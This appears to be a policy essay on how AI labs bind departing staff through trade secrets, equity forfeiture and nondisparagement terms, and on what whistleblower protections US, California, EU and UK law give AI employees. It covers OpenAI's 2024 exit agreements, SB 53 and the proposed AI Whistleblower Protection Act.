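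Companies also use trade secret arguments to resist public disclosure. California requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it takes trade secrets without compensation (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

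Only the government and the owner of a trade secret can enforce it under the federal act, and owners have commercial reasons for choosing whom to sue. In its complaint against Li, xAI warned that the files could save competitors billions of dollars and years of engineering. A lab might sue a careful rival that threatens its sales but ignore a reckless start-up that doesn't. It can also settle by licensing the secret to the company it sued, much as an employer can waive a non-compete for a fee.

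## Can equity hold departing staff to a promise, and what happened when OpenAI tied it to silence?

Equity gives a lab power over former staff, because they often can't sell their shares for years and the shares may be most of what they own. Until May 2024, OpenAI used this power to stop former employees from criticizing it. A lab could instead make former employees' shares depend on how safely they work elsewhere. No frontier lab is known to have tried this, and someone would have to judge what former employees did inside a rival company.

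### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

In 2024 OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave holders a claim on the company's future profits. The units vested over time, and employees assumed that vested units were theirs to keep, like salary already paid.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that departing employees could lose their vested units if they didn't sign a restrictive exit agreement. Five days later Vox published documents that showed how the threat worked:

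1. The papers that set up the company holding staff equity made vested units disappear if a leaver didn't sign a general release within 60 days. A general release is usually a promise not to sue.
2. When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a separation letter that repeated the 60-day condition, along with the release itself.
3. The release went far beyond a promise not to sue. It forbade the leaver to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their life, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

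All that the leaver got for signing was the units they had already earned.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing staff only seven days to sign, although the equity papers allowed 60. It resisted when one of them asked for an extra week to review the documents. It warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

One former employee rejected the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he might not be able to sell them. Because OpenAI was private, staff could sell only in tender offers, which were sales to investors that the company arranged. The equity papers gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who took part. They also let it reduce a fired employee's vested units to zero.

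A former employee shut out of every tender offer would still own their units, so OpenAI could truthfully deny taking them back. But they might wait many years to get any money for the units. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That reassured those who had joined rivals, but not those who had refused to sign.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

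Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned two years later because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign the exit agreement.

According to TIME, the equity at stake was worth about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value but estimated that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was about $350,000 or less.

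He wrote online that he wanted to keep his ability to criticize OpenAI. He wasn't sure yet what he would say, was a little scared of media attention, and didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he couldn't reveal the company's secrets.

Most departing employees signed, according to Vox. The terms barred them from warning their colleagues about the agreement, so people still at OpenAI had little chance of learning what they would face when they left. Kokotajlo was free to describe his choice, and he confirmed publicly that he had given up the equity. He later joined current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI.

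### Who at OpenAI knew about the terms

On May 18, the day after Piper's article appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised that it wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said he hadn't known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

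The signatures on the documents made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the equity papers, including the 60-day condition, on April 10, 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president for personnel, had signed the separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the nondisparagement term.

Altman's signature doesn't prove he knew that OpenAI could cancel vested units, because chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading every page. But that power affected much of what OpenAI paid its staff, and other executives had signed letters that stated the threat plainly. OpenAI didn't respond when Vox asked whether Altman's account contradicted the papers he had signed.

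The dispute continued into April 2025, when Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a federal court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of company practices and how involved he was in them, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, made the statement in support of a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Under the old exit terms, a signatory who criticized OpenAI publicly like this could have lost all the equity they had earned.

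### The release of May 23, 2024

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it hadn't canceled any vested units and wouldn't do so, whether or not they had signed. On its face, this promise covered Kokotajlo too. The company also removed nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

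A term is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior people are most likely to have had the bargaining power to get such a promise. They also tend to know the most about how a company makes decisions, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed critics quiet.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. At the time, its authors could find only five who had publicly said they had been released. Their list of former staff included people who had gone on to test or regulate AI, such as Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of the British institute. The authors found it hard to trust evaluations of a company by people who might be unable to criticize it.

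The small number is only weak evidence that the other signatories remained bound, because most people have no reason to announce a change to an old contract. A government test that finds a flaw in a model isn't obviously disparagement either. But while the agreements were secret, a government hiring an evaluator couldn't be sure the candidate was free to speak.

Bloomberg's account of the message does not mention OpenAI's power to exclude people from tender offers. Vox urged the company to give up that power as well, since former employees still needed its permission to sell their units.

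### Could OpenAI have enforced the terms?

No court ruled on the exit agreement, but departing employees had a good argument that the promise of silence was void. A contract requires each side to give something, and if the units already belonged to the employee, OpenAI gave nothing in return for lifelong silence. Someone who had agreed years earlier to sign a "general release" also wouldn't expect it to forbid all criticism.

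California also bars employers from making people sign away wage claims to get wages they are owed, though a court might not treat profit units as wages. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI could have replied that the units were conditional from the start. Someone who hadn't signed a release would then never have fully earned them, so letting that person keep them would have been real payment for silence. This argument is stronger for an ordinary release of legal claims than for a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI's power over tender offers would have been harder to challenge because the documents granted it explicitly. Even so, courts sometimes stop a company from using broad discretion in bad faith.

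The terms could silence people whether or not a court would have enforced them. Suppose someone holds $2 million in units and a lawyer gives them a 90% chance of winning. Refusing to sign still costs them, on average,

$$0.10 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$200{,}000,$$

plus legal fees and perhaps years in which they can't sell. Signing costs nothing that day unless they already plan to criticize the company. Most people would sign, and later, when they did have something to say, they would remember the promise. Because they couldn't mention the agreement, they also couldn't easily find other leavers and share the cost of challenging it.

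Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's units is therefore a weak defense, because OpenAI didn't need to cancel any units to keep people silent as long as they believed it might.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 it emerged that Anthropic had also asked some departing staff for secret promises not to criticize it. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, responded that the company had never tied such a promise to vested equity. He said it had included standard nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

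McCandlish wrote that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1. He said that anyone who had signed such a term was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people who signed them could mention the term.

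Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed that last claim. He wrote that the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signatories to reveal the nondisparagement term, and that calling them unclear looked like a lie. A former employee confirmed that their own agreement had been "very explicit" on this point, but thought McCandlish might not have known about it. By then, Anthropic had released this person from the whole agreement. The company replied that it wasn't denying having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone could now say whether they had signed one. It would still honor mutual agreements.

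Far less money was at stake than at OpenAI. Severance is often a few weeks' or months' pay, and someone who turns it down keeps all the equity they have earned. One participant in the discussion had received severance templates for a start-up from an investor and a law firm, and both included nondisparagement and confidentiality terms. Another former Anthropic employee, who left in June 2023, never received such an offer.

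But Anthropic's secrecy did some of the same damage, because outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether they were content or had taken money to stay quiet. Anthropic's promise not to enforce the terms covered only safety concerns. A signatory who wanted to criticize the company's lobbying or its treatment of staff would have had to decide whether that counted as safety, or ask for a full release.

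### What the labs say about such terms now

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked labs whether any of their agreements could deter people from disclosing AI risks. It published the answers in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) then scored the companies' policies out of ten. One score measured how explicitly a policy states that confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety.

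| Lab | Its answer about restrictive terms | Score for explicit exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Apparently, that its agreements contain none | 10 |
| OpenAI | Confidentiality terms may limit some public disclosure, but not reports inside the company or to regulators. It has no nondisparagement terms except mutual ones | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | Apparently, that its terms limit only public disclosure | 7 |
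| Meta | Did not take part | 0 |
| xAI | Apparently none | 0 |

A zero means the institute found no clear promise from a company not to silence its former staff, which doesn't prove that the company silences them. The answers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave former employees free to tell a regulator about a danger, but perhaps not a newspaper. Being unable to go to the press would matter most when a lab breaks a voluntary commitment, because there may be no regulator with the power to act.

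Meta still enforces a nondisparagement term. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed one when she left and later wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The dispute isn't mainly about AI, but it shows any Meta researcher who has signed a similar agreement that the company is willing to enforce it. By July 2026 the institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought this enforcement undermined it.

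### When a company may take equity back

OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts readily let a company cancel a former employee's pay if that person joins a competitor.

In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), six partners had left a financial firm and, according to the firm, begun competing with it. The partnership agreement entitled departing partners to payments over four years but canceled any unpaid ones if they competed. A lower court refused to enforce this condition because it was an unreasonable restraint of trade. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a non-compete forbids competing work, while this condition left the partners free to compete if they gave up the money. It concluded that courts should enforce such a condition like any other contract term, barring bad faith or similarly extreme circumstances.

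The partners in *Cantor Fitzgerald* were sophisticated people who had negotiated over large sums, so it was unclear whether the rule covered ordinary employees. That December, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *LKQ v. Rutledge* that the rule wasn't limited to partnerships and did cover them. Robert Rutledge, a plant manager at the car parts company LKQ, had received shares on the condition that he wouldn't join a competitor soon after leaving. He joined one, and LKQ demanded the money he had made from the shares.

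A Delaware court might therefore accept a forfeiture condition even where it would refuse to enforce a non-compete. For a researcher with $10 million in undelivered shares, the two could have much the same effect.

California takes the opposite view. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), a company stopped a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor. The California Supreme Court held the condition void under section 16600, the same law that voids non-competes. A California lab therefore can't financially penalize people for joining a rival.

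Companies in California can still cancel shares that an employee hasn't yet earned. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker took part of his pay in discounted shares that he would lose if he resigned within two years. He resigned early, and the state's Supreme Court let the company keep the shares. Researchers who leave before their shares vest take the same kind of loss. Holding unvested shares also gives them a reason to resist a pause that would make those shares less valuable.

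A lab can't easily avoid California's rule by writing Delaware law into its contracts. State law generally lets people who live and work in California reject that term if their employer imposed it as a condition of the job. The protection doesn't apply to employees whose own lawyers negotiated the term, so it may be weakest for the most senior researchers.

### Clawback rules for executives and bankers

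Regulators sometimes require companies to take pay back. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, a listed company that corrects a serious error in its accounts must recover any bonus its top executives received because of the error. The rule reaches back three years and covers former executives. It applies even if they did nothing wrong, so the company only has to recalculate what they should have received. Anthropic has been subject to this rule since it listed its shares in November 2026, but skipping a weapons test wouldn't trigger it.

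Rules for bankers do involve judgments about behavior. In 2015 Britain began requiring large banks to have contracts that let them take back bonuses for at least seven years after the award, for reasons such as misconduct or a serious failure to manage risk. Bankers could get around this by moving to a new employer that replaced their old bonuses. From 2017, British rules let the old bank report misconduct it discovered later, so the new one could reduce or recover the replacement.

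American boards have also taken back large sums on their own initiative. After staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, its board took back or canceled about $75 million in pay awarded to two executives who had already left by the time it acted in April 2017.

These rules and decisions show that a company can use pay to hold people to account after they leave. But they all concern what people did in their old job, where the company has the records and can interview witnesses, while a departing researcher's safety duty would concern what they do in their next job.

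### Could equity depend on safe conduct instead?

Suppose the lab in the invented case adds a condition to $4 million of the researcher's shares. The lab will deliver $1 million of them on each of the first four anniversaries of the researcher's departure, much as Cantor Fitzgerald paid its former partners over four years. The researcher loses any undelivered shares if they work on the release of a frontier model that nobody has tested for its ability to help make biological weapons. They may still join any company and criticize anyone.

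Let $F$ be the value of the undelivered shares, $p$ the chance that someone discovers and proves a breach, and $B$ what the researcher would gain by breaking the promise. A researcher who cares only about money keeps it if

$$p \times F > B.$$

If $p$ is 25%, the condition is worth $1 million as a deterrent during the first year, when all $4 million is still at risk, and $250,000 after the third anniversary. A rival that badly wanted to release its model could offer a larger bonus or agree in advance to replace any shares the researcher lost. Britain's rules on replaced bonuses dealt with a similar problem in banking, but no such rule covers AI labs. The condition would work better on people who already want to keep the promise and need a good reason to refuse a manager's request.

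The old lab would be a poor judge of whether the researcher had kept the promise. It would save money whenever it found a breach, and it might want to punish people who join competitors. It also couldn't see what happened at the new employer. An innocent researcher would struggle to prove that someone had run the tests, because the records would belong to the new employer and might be trade secrets. An independent arbitrator could examine them in private, but the new employer never signed the agreement and could refuse to hand them over. Giving any forfeited shares to a charity would at least remove the old lab's financial reason to find a breach.

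The contract could avoid these problems by using a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the new employer published its test results before releasing the model. But then the researcher could lose $1 million a year because of someone else's decision. Most people would respond by avoiding companies that don't publish results, so the condition would work like a non-compete covering those companies. Delaware courts would probably allow it, since they accept forfeiture for joining any competitor. A California court could well strike it down for the reason given in *Muggill*. A condition limited to the researcher's own tasks might have a better chance there, but no well-known case has tested one.

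### What happens once the shares are sold

A lab loses most of its power over former employees when they sell their shares. It could write a contract that lets it recover the proceeds, as LKQ tried to do, but it might then have to sue someone who had already paid tax on the money and spent the rest. Selling becomes much easier once a company lists its shares. Former Anthropic staff no longer depend on the company to arrange a sale, though they may face temporary limits on selling after the listing.

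A lab could delay delivery for ten years instead of four. Recruits would then value the shares less, and a competitor could attract them with shares that have no such condition.

A longer delay would also give people a reason to stay quiet, even if no contract required it. If a former employee held $2 million in unsold shares and published a warning that cut the lab's value by 5%, they would lose $100,000. In July 2026 a researcher named Ho, who had just left OpenAI to start a company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity there was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressing about what would happen to it.

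Jacob Coxon avoided this conflict at Anthropic by leaving in September 2026, after four months and two months before his first shares would have vested. His resignation post, which warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, drew more than 115 million views. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. That made his warning more credible, though he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. The wealth he gave up was also much less certain than what Kokotajlo risked, since Kokotajlo had already earned his units.

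### How a safety condition could buy silence

A lab could also use a badly written safety condition to silence people. Suppose a former employee publishes the results of a weapons test that the lab ignored. The lab might call this unsafe conduct because the results could help an attacker, and cancel the person's shares. Sometimes the lab would be right about the danger, so exempting all disclosures wouldn't work either.

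The contract would have to define narrowly which technical details the person must keep secret, and protect criticism and reports to the authorities. It would also have to be public, so that outsiders knew what former staff couldn't say. The lab would need to give up any separate power to decide who may sell equity, since OpenAI turned to that power when a departing employee challenged its first threat.

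Even then, people might be more cautious than the contract required. A specialist in weapons tests might turn down a job at a careless lab, where they could do the most good, for fear that someone would later blame them for a model they had tried to fix.

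## Who is protected when reporting a broken safety promise?

An employee of a large California lab can tell the state's attorney general that the lab broke its published safety framework, and the lab may not punish them for it. This protection exists because SB 53 made breaking the framework illegal. A lab that breaks a promise it made outside that framework may be acting legally, and American law then gives most staff little protection for reporting it. Former staff have less certain protection than current staff, and hardly any American law protects people at private companies who go to the press.

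### The gap that the "Right to Warn" letter named

On June 4, 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released most former staff from their nondisparagement terms, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much, because they "focus on illegal activity" and no law yet covered many of the risks. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

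1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
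4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

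Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A lab's internal test finds that users can get its new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from rivals, the lab releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so they doubt that an employee fired for telling a government agency could win a case against the lab.

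### What American law already protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Four sets of rules matter most to AI staff in California:

| Rule | Subject of the report | Does it cover former staff? | Reports to officials | Reports to the press or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | A suspected violation of law | Unclear if they report after leaving | Yes | No |
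| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible violation of securities law | Yes | Only to the SEC | No |
| Federal trade secret immunity | A suspected violation of law | Yes | Yes, in confidence | No |
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | They don't mention former staff | Attorney general and federal authorities | No |

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate it. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for safety.

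Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from punishing someone for a report they made in a former job. A California lab therefore can't legally fire a researcher for reporting their previous lab while working there. It is less clear whether the section protects someone who resigns before reporting, because it protects employees.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone from impeding people from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. A company can break this rule by imposing an agreement that would discourage such reports, even if nobody stays silent because of it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million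 penalty. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations. One said the contracts sent a message that OpenAI didn't want employees "talking to federal regulators", according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. Removing those terms wouldn't fix a confidentiality agreement that lacked the exception.

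The SEC is the right place to report a broken safety promise only if the lab misled investors, for instance by telling them that it tests every model when it doesn't. Such a report is more likely to matter at a listed company, whose public statements can move its share price. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who report only inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports of fraud on shareholders, but mainly at listed companies and their contractors.

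The federal trade secret immunity, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also lets them include the secret in a sealed court filing. The immunity covers individuals in general, so it still applies after they leave a job. Employers that don't mention it in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors can't claim extra damages or legal fees from those people in a federal trade secret suit.

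This immunity covers only liability under trade secret law. A lab might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, although a court could refuse to enforce an agreement that stops someone from reporting a crime or other violation. The immunity also doesn't excuse someone who breaks into files.

New York's law is broader than California's section 1102.5. It protects staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law, and it covers former employees and contractors. A researcher in a lab's New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

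### What SB 53 changed in California

SB 53 partly closed the gap by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A large developer must now follow its published framework, so any employee who reasonably believes it hasn't can report a violation of law under section 1102.5. Employees can report other violations of SB 53 in the same way, such as failing to report a critical safety incident to the state or making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that staff previously had no legal protection for correcting a company's public statements about its safety framework, although they may still correct them only to the authorities.

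A separate part of SB 53 protects reports of danger when nobody has broken a law, but only for a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could decide that this includes everyone who works on information security, since those incidents include some thefts of model weights, or only a few members of the safety team. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, early versions of the bill also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them.

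The danger must also be specific and substantial, and it must meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't count. A model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents might not count either.

In Bullock and Arnold's case, the tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, though an attack on infrastructure could also kill people. Even if it did, a cyberattack counts under SB 53 only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in their case a human attacker might direct it. So SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the employee for reporting the danger itself. It might protect them for reporting the lab's misleading statements, if those statements concerned a catastrophic risk.

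A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. It also points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when the company has broken no law. Going to the press is not explicitly protected, even in an emergency.

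Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, the company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. But nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel.

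If a lab punishes a covered employee, the employee must show that their report contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. A judge can order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from reporting. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very small for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

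SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, but it forbids a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting. Someone who signed an exit agreement on their last day could argue that the lab can't enforce a term blocking such reports, because they were still an employee when they signed.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792, in May 2025. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R.3460, in the House. The Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of these:

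- a security failure that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system
- a violation of federal law related to developing or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The bill forbids retaliation in the terms of both employment and "post-employment", so it might cover an employer that blacklists someone who has already left.

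A whistleblower would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, they could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury trial. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration.

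The bill has met little open opposition but hasn't moved easily through Congress. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress had yet to agree on a final text, and it was unclear whether that text would protect AI whistleblowers. A draft of a much larger AI bill, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

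Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose many changes. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps AI staff raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research group. They first object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law has this test, and they fear an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, while the company could cite almost any response as a defense. This may be too pessimistic, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe that such a failure occurred. But an employee who doesn't know how managers responded to a danger may struggle to show that their belief was reasonable.

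The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. Reporting that a lab broke its framework in violation of SB 53 would therefore count as reporting an "AI violation" only if the breach also involved a serious danger or broke a federal law. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and protect staff who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

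The bill also omits outside evaluators. A lab may invite an independent organization to test a model before release, and the organization's researchers may discover that the lab has misreported the results. They aren't the lab's employees or contractors, so the bill wouldn't stop the lab from cutting off their access in retaliation for reporting this. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

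Lost equity is a harder problem because courts disagree about how to treat unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues estimate that an engineer at Anthropic typically receives about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a lab fires such an engineer for making a report and they are out of work for a year, doubling their lost pay gives them about $557,000 if a court counts only cash, or about $1.1 million if it counts equity too. The engineer can't know in advance which amount to expect. Foreign staff may face a greater loss, because many depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country, and the bill doesn't mention immigration status.

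The bill would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable, but a lab could still ask staff to sign broad promises of silence, and many people would obey them. Gitau and colleagues would forbid such terms outright, as the SEC's rule does. They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. A lab with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $500 million, compared with $10,000 under California's Labor Code.

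Finally, the bill doesn't protect people who go to the press. Bullock and Arnold think this limit protects companies' legitimate secrets. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Federal employees already have a similar protection that AI staff at private companies lack, although Gitau and colleagues describe their proposal as unprecedented in the United States. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that whistleblower law could protect an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights.

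### Stronger protection in Europe

From August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive covers reports about breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They can report to their company or a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has a dedicated channel for reports about AI. The directive also covers reports about conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. People who reasonably believe they must reveal confidential information to expose a breach generally aren't liable for doing so.

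Someone who goes public keeps this protection in some circumstances. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarizes them in an appendix for EU staff:

- They reported the problem, and nobody took appropriate action within the time the law allows.
- They reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
- They reasonably believe that an official report would lead to retaliation, or that someone might hide or destroy the evidence.

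These conditions are close to those Gitau and colleagues propose for the American bill. The European rules still concern breaches of law, but skipping a safety test is more likely to be illegal under the AI Act than under SB 53. A researcher who has only worked in California would probably struggle to use the directive, even if the lab sells its model in Europe.

Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law instead. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It also voids contract terms that prevent such reports. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that people can sue over retaliation that happens after they leave. British law also protects disclosures to the press, but under strict conditions.

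### What the labs' own policies allow

A company can promise to protect reports that the law does not cover. Anthropic has a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including breaches that are legal. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first published version. Staff and board members could report anonymously through an outside platform, and research partners apparently could too. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic has separate, unpublished policies for other kinds of misconduct.

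In March 2026 Anthropic updated its reporting policy to add more reporting channels and let employees ask informally about possible violations. The update also aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had dropped the company's broad commitment to pause. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause can still object, but in most circumstances can no longer report its failure to pause as a breach.

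Anthropic's clause on reporting outside the company covers violations of law. If the company skipped a test that only its voluntary policy required, an employee could report this to Kaplan, but the clause wouldn't clearly let them tell a regulator. Anthropic treats internal reports about the policy as legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI couldn't tell which law Anthropic meant.

OpenAI's policy is broader. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, and gives noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework as an example. The compliance team reviews each safety concern with experts and can send it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, not to serve as a formal investigation, so it could end with managers confirming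 that they had meant to skip the test.

Under the policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling OpenAI first. These authorities include Congress and any agency that can legally receive reports, and the policy links to the California attorney general's hotline. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Its main text covers current staff and others who provide services to OpenAI, and only the EU appendix mentions former employees. On its *Raising Concerns Policy* web page, OpenAI adds that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

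AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive any frontier lab had published. It also found that the policy omits some things SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the whistleblower. AIWI warned that a company's policy usually gives staff no rights they can enforce in court unless it explicitly grants them. Someone OpenAI fired for a report that no law protects might therefore be unable to enforce the policy, and would be relying on another voluntary commitment from the same company.

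Reporting inside the company can also be risky. According to AIWI, about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who didn't:

$$\frac{95/75}{5/25} \approx 6.3$$

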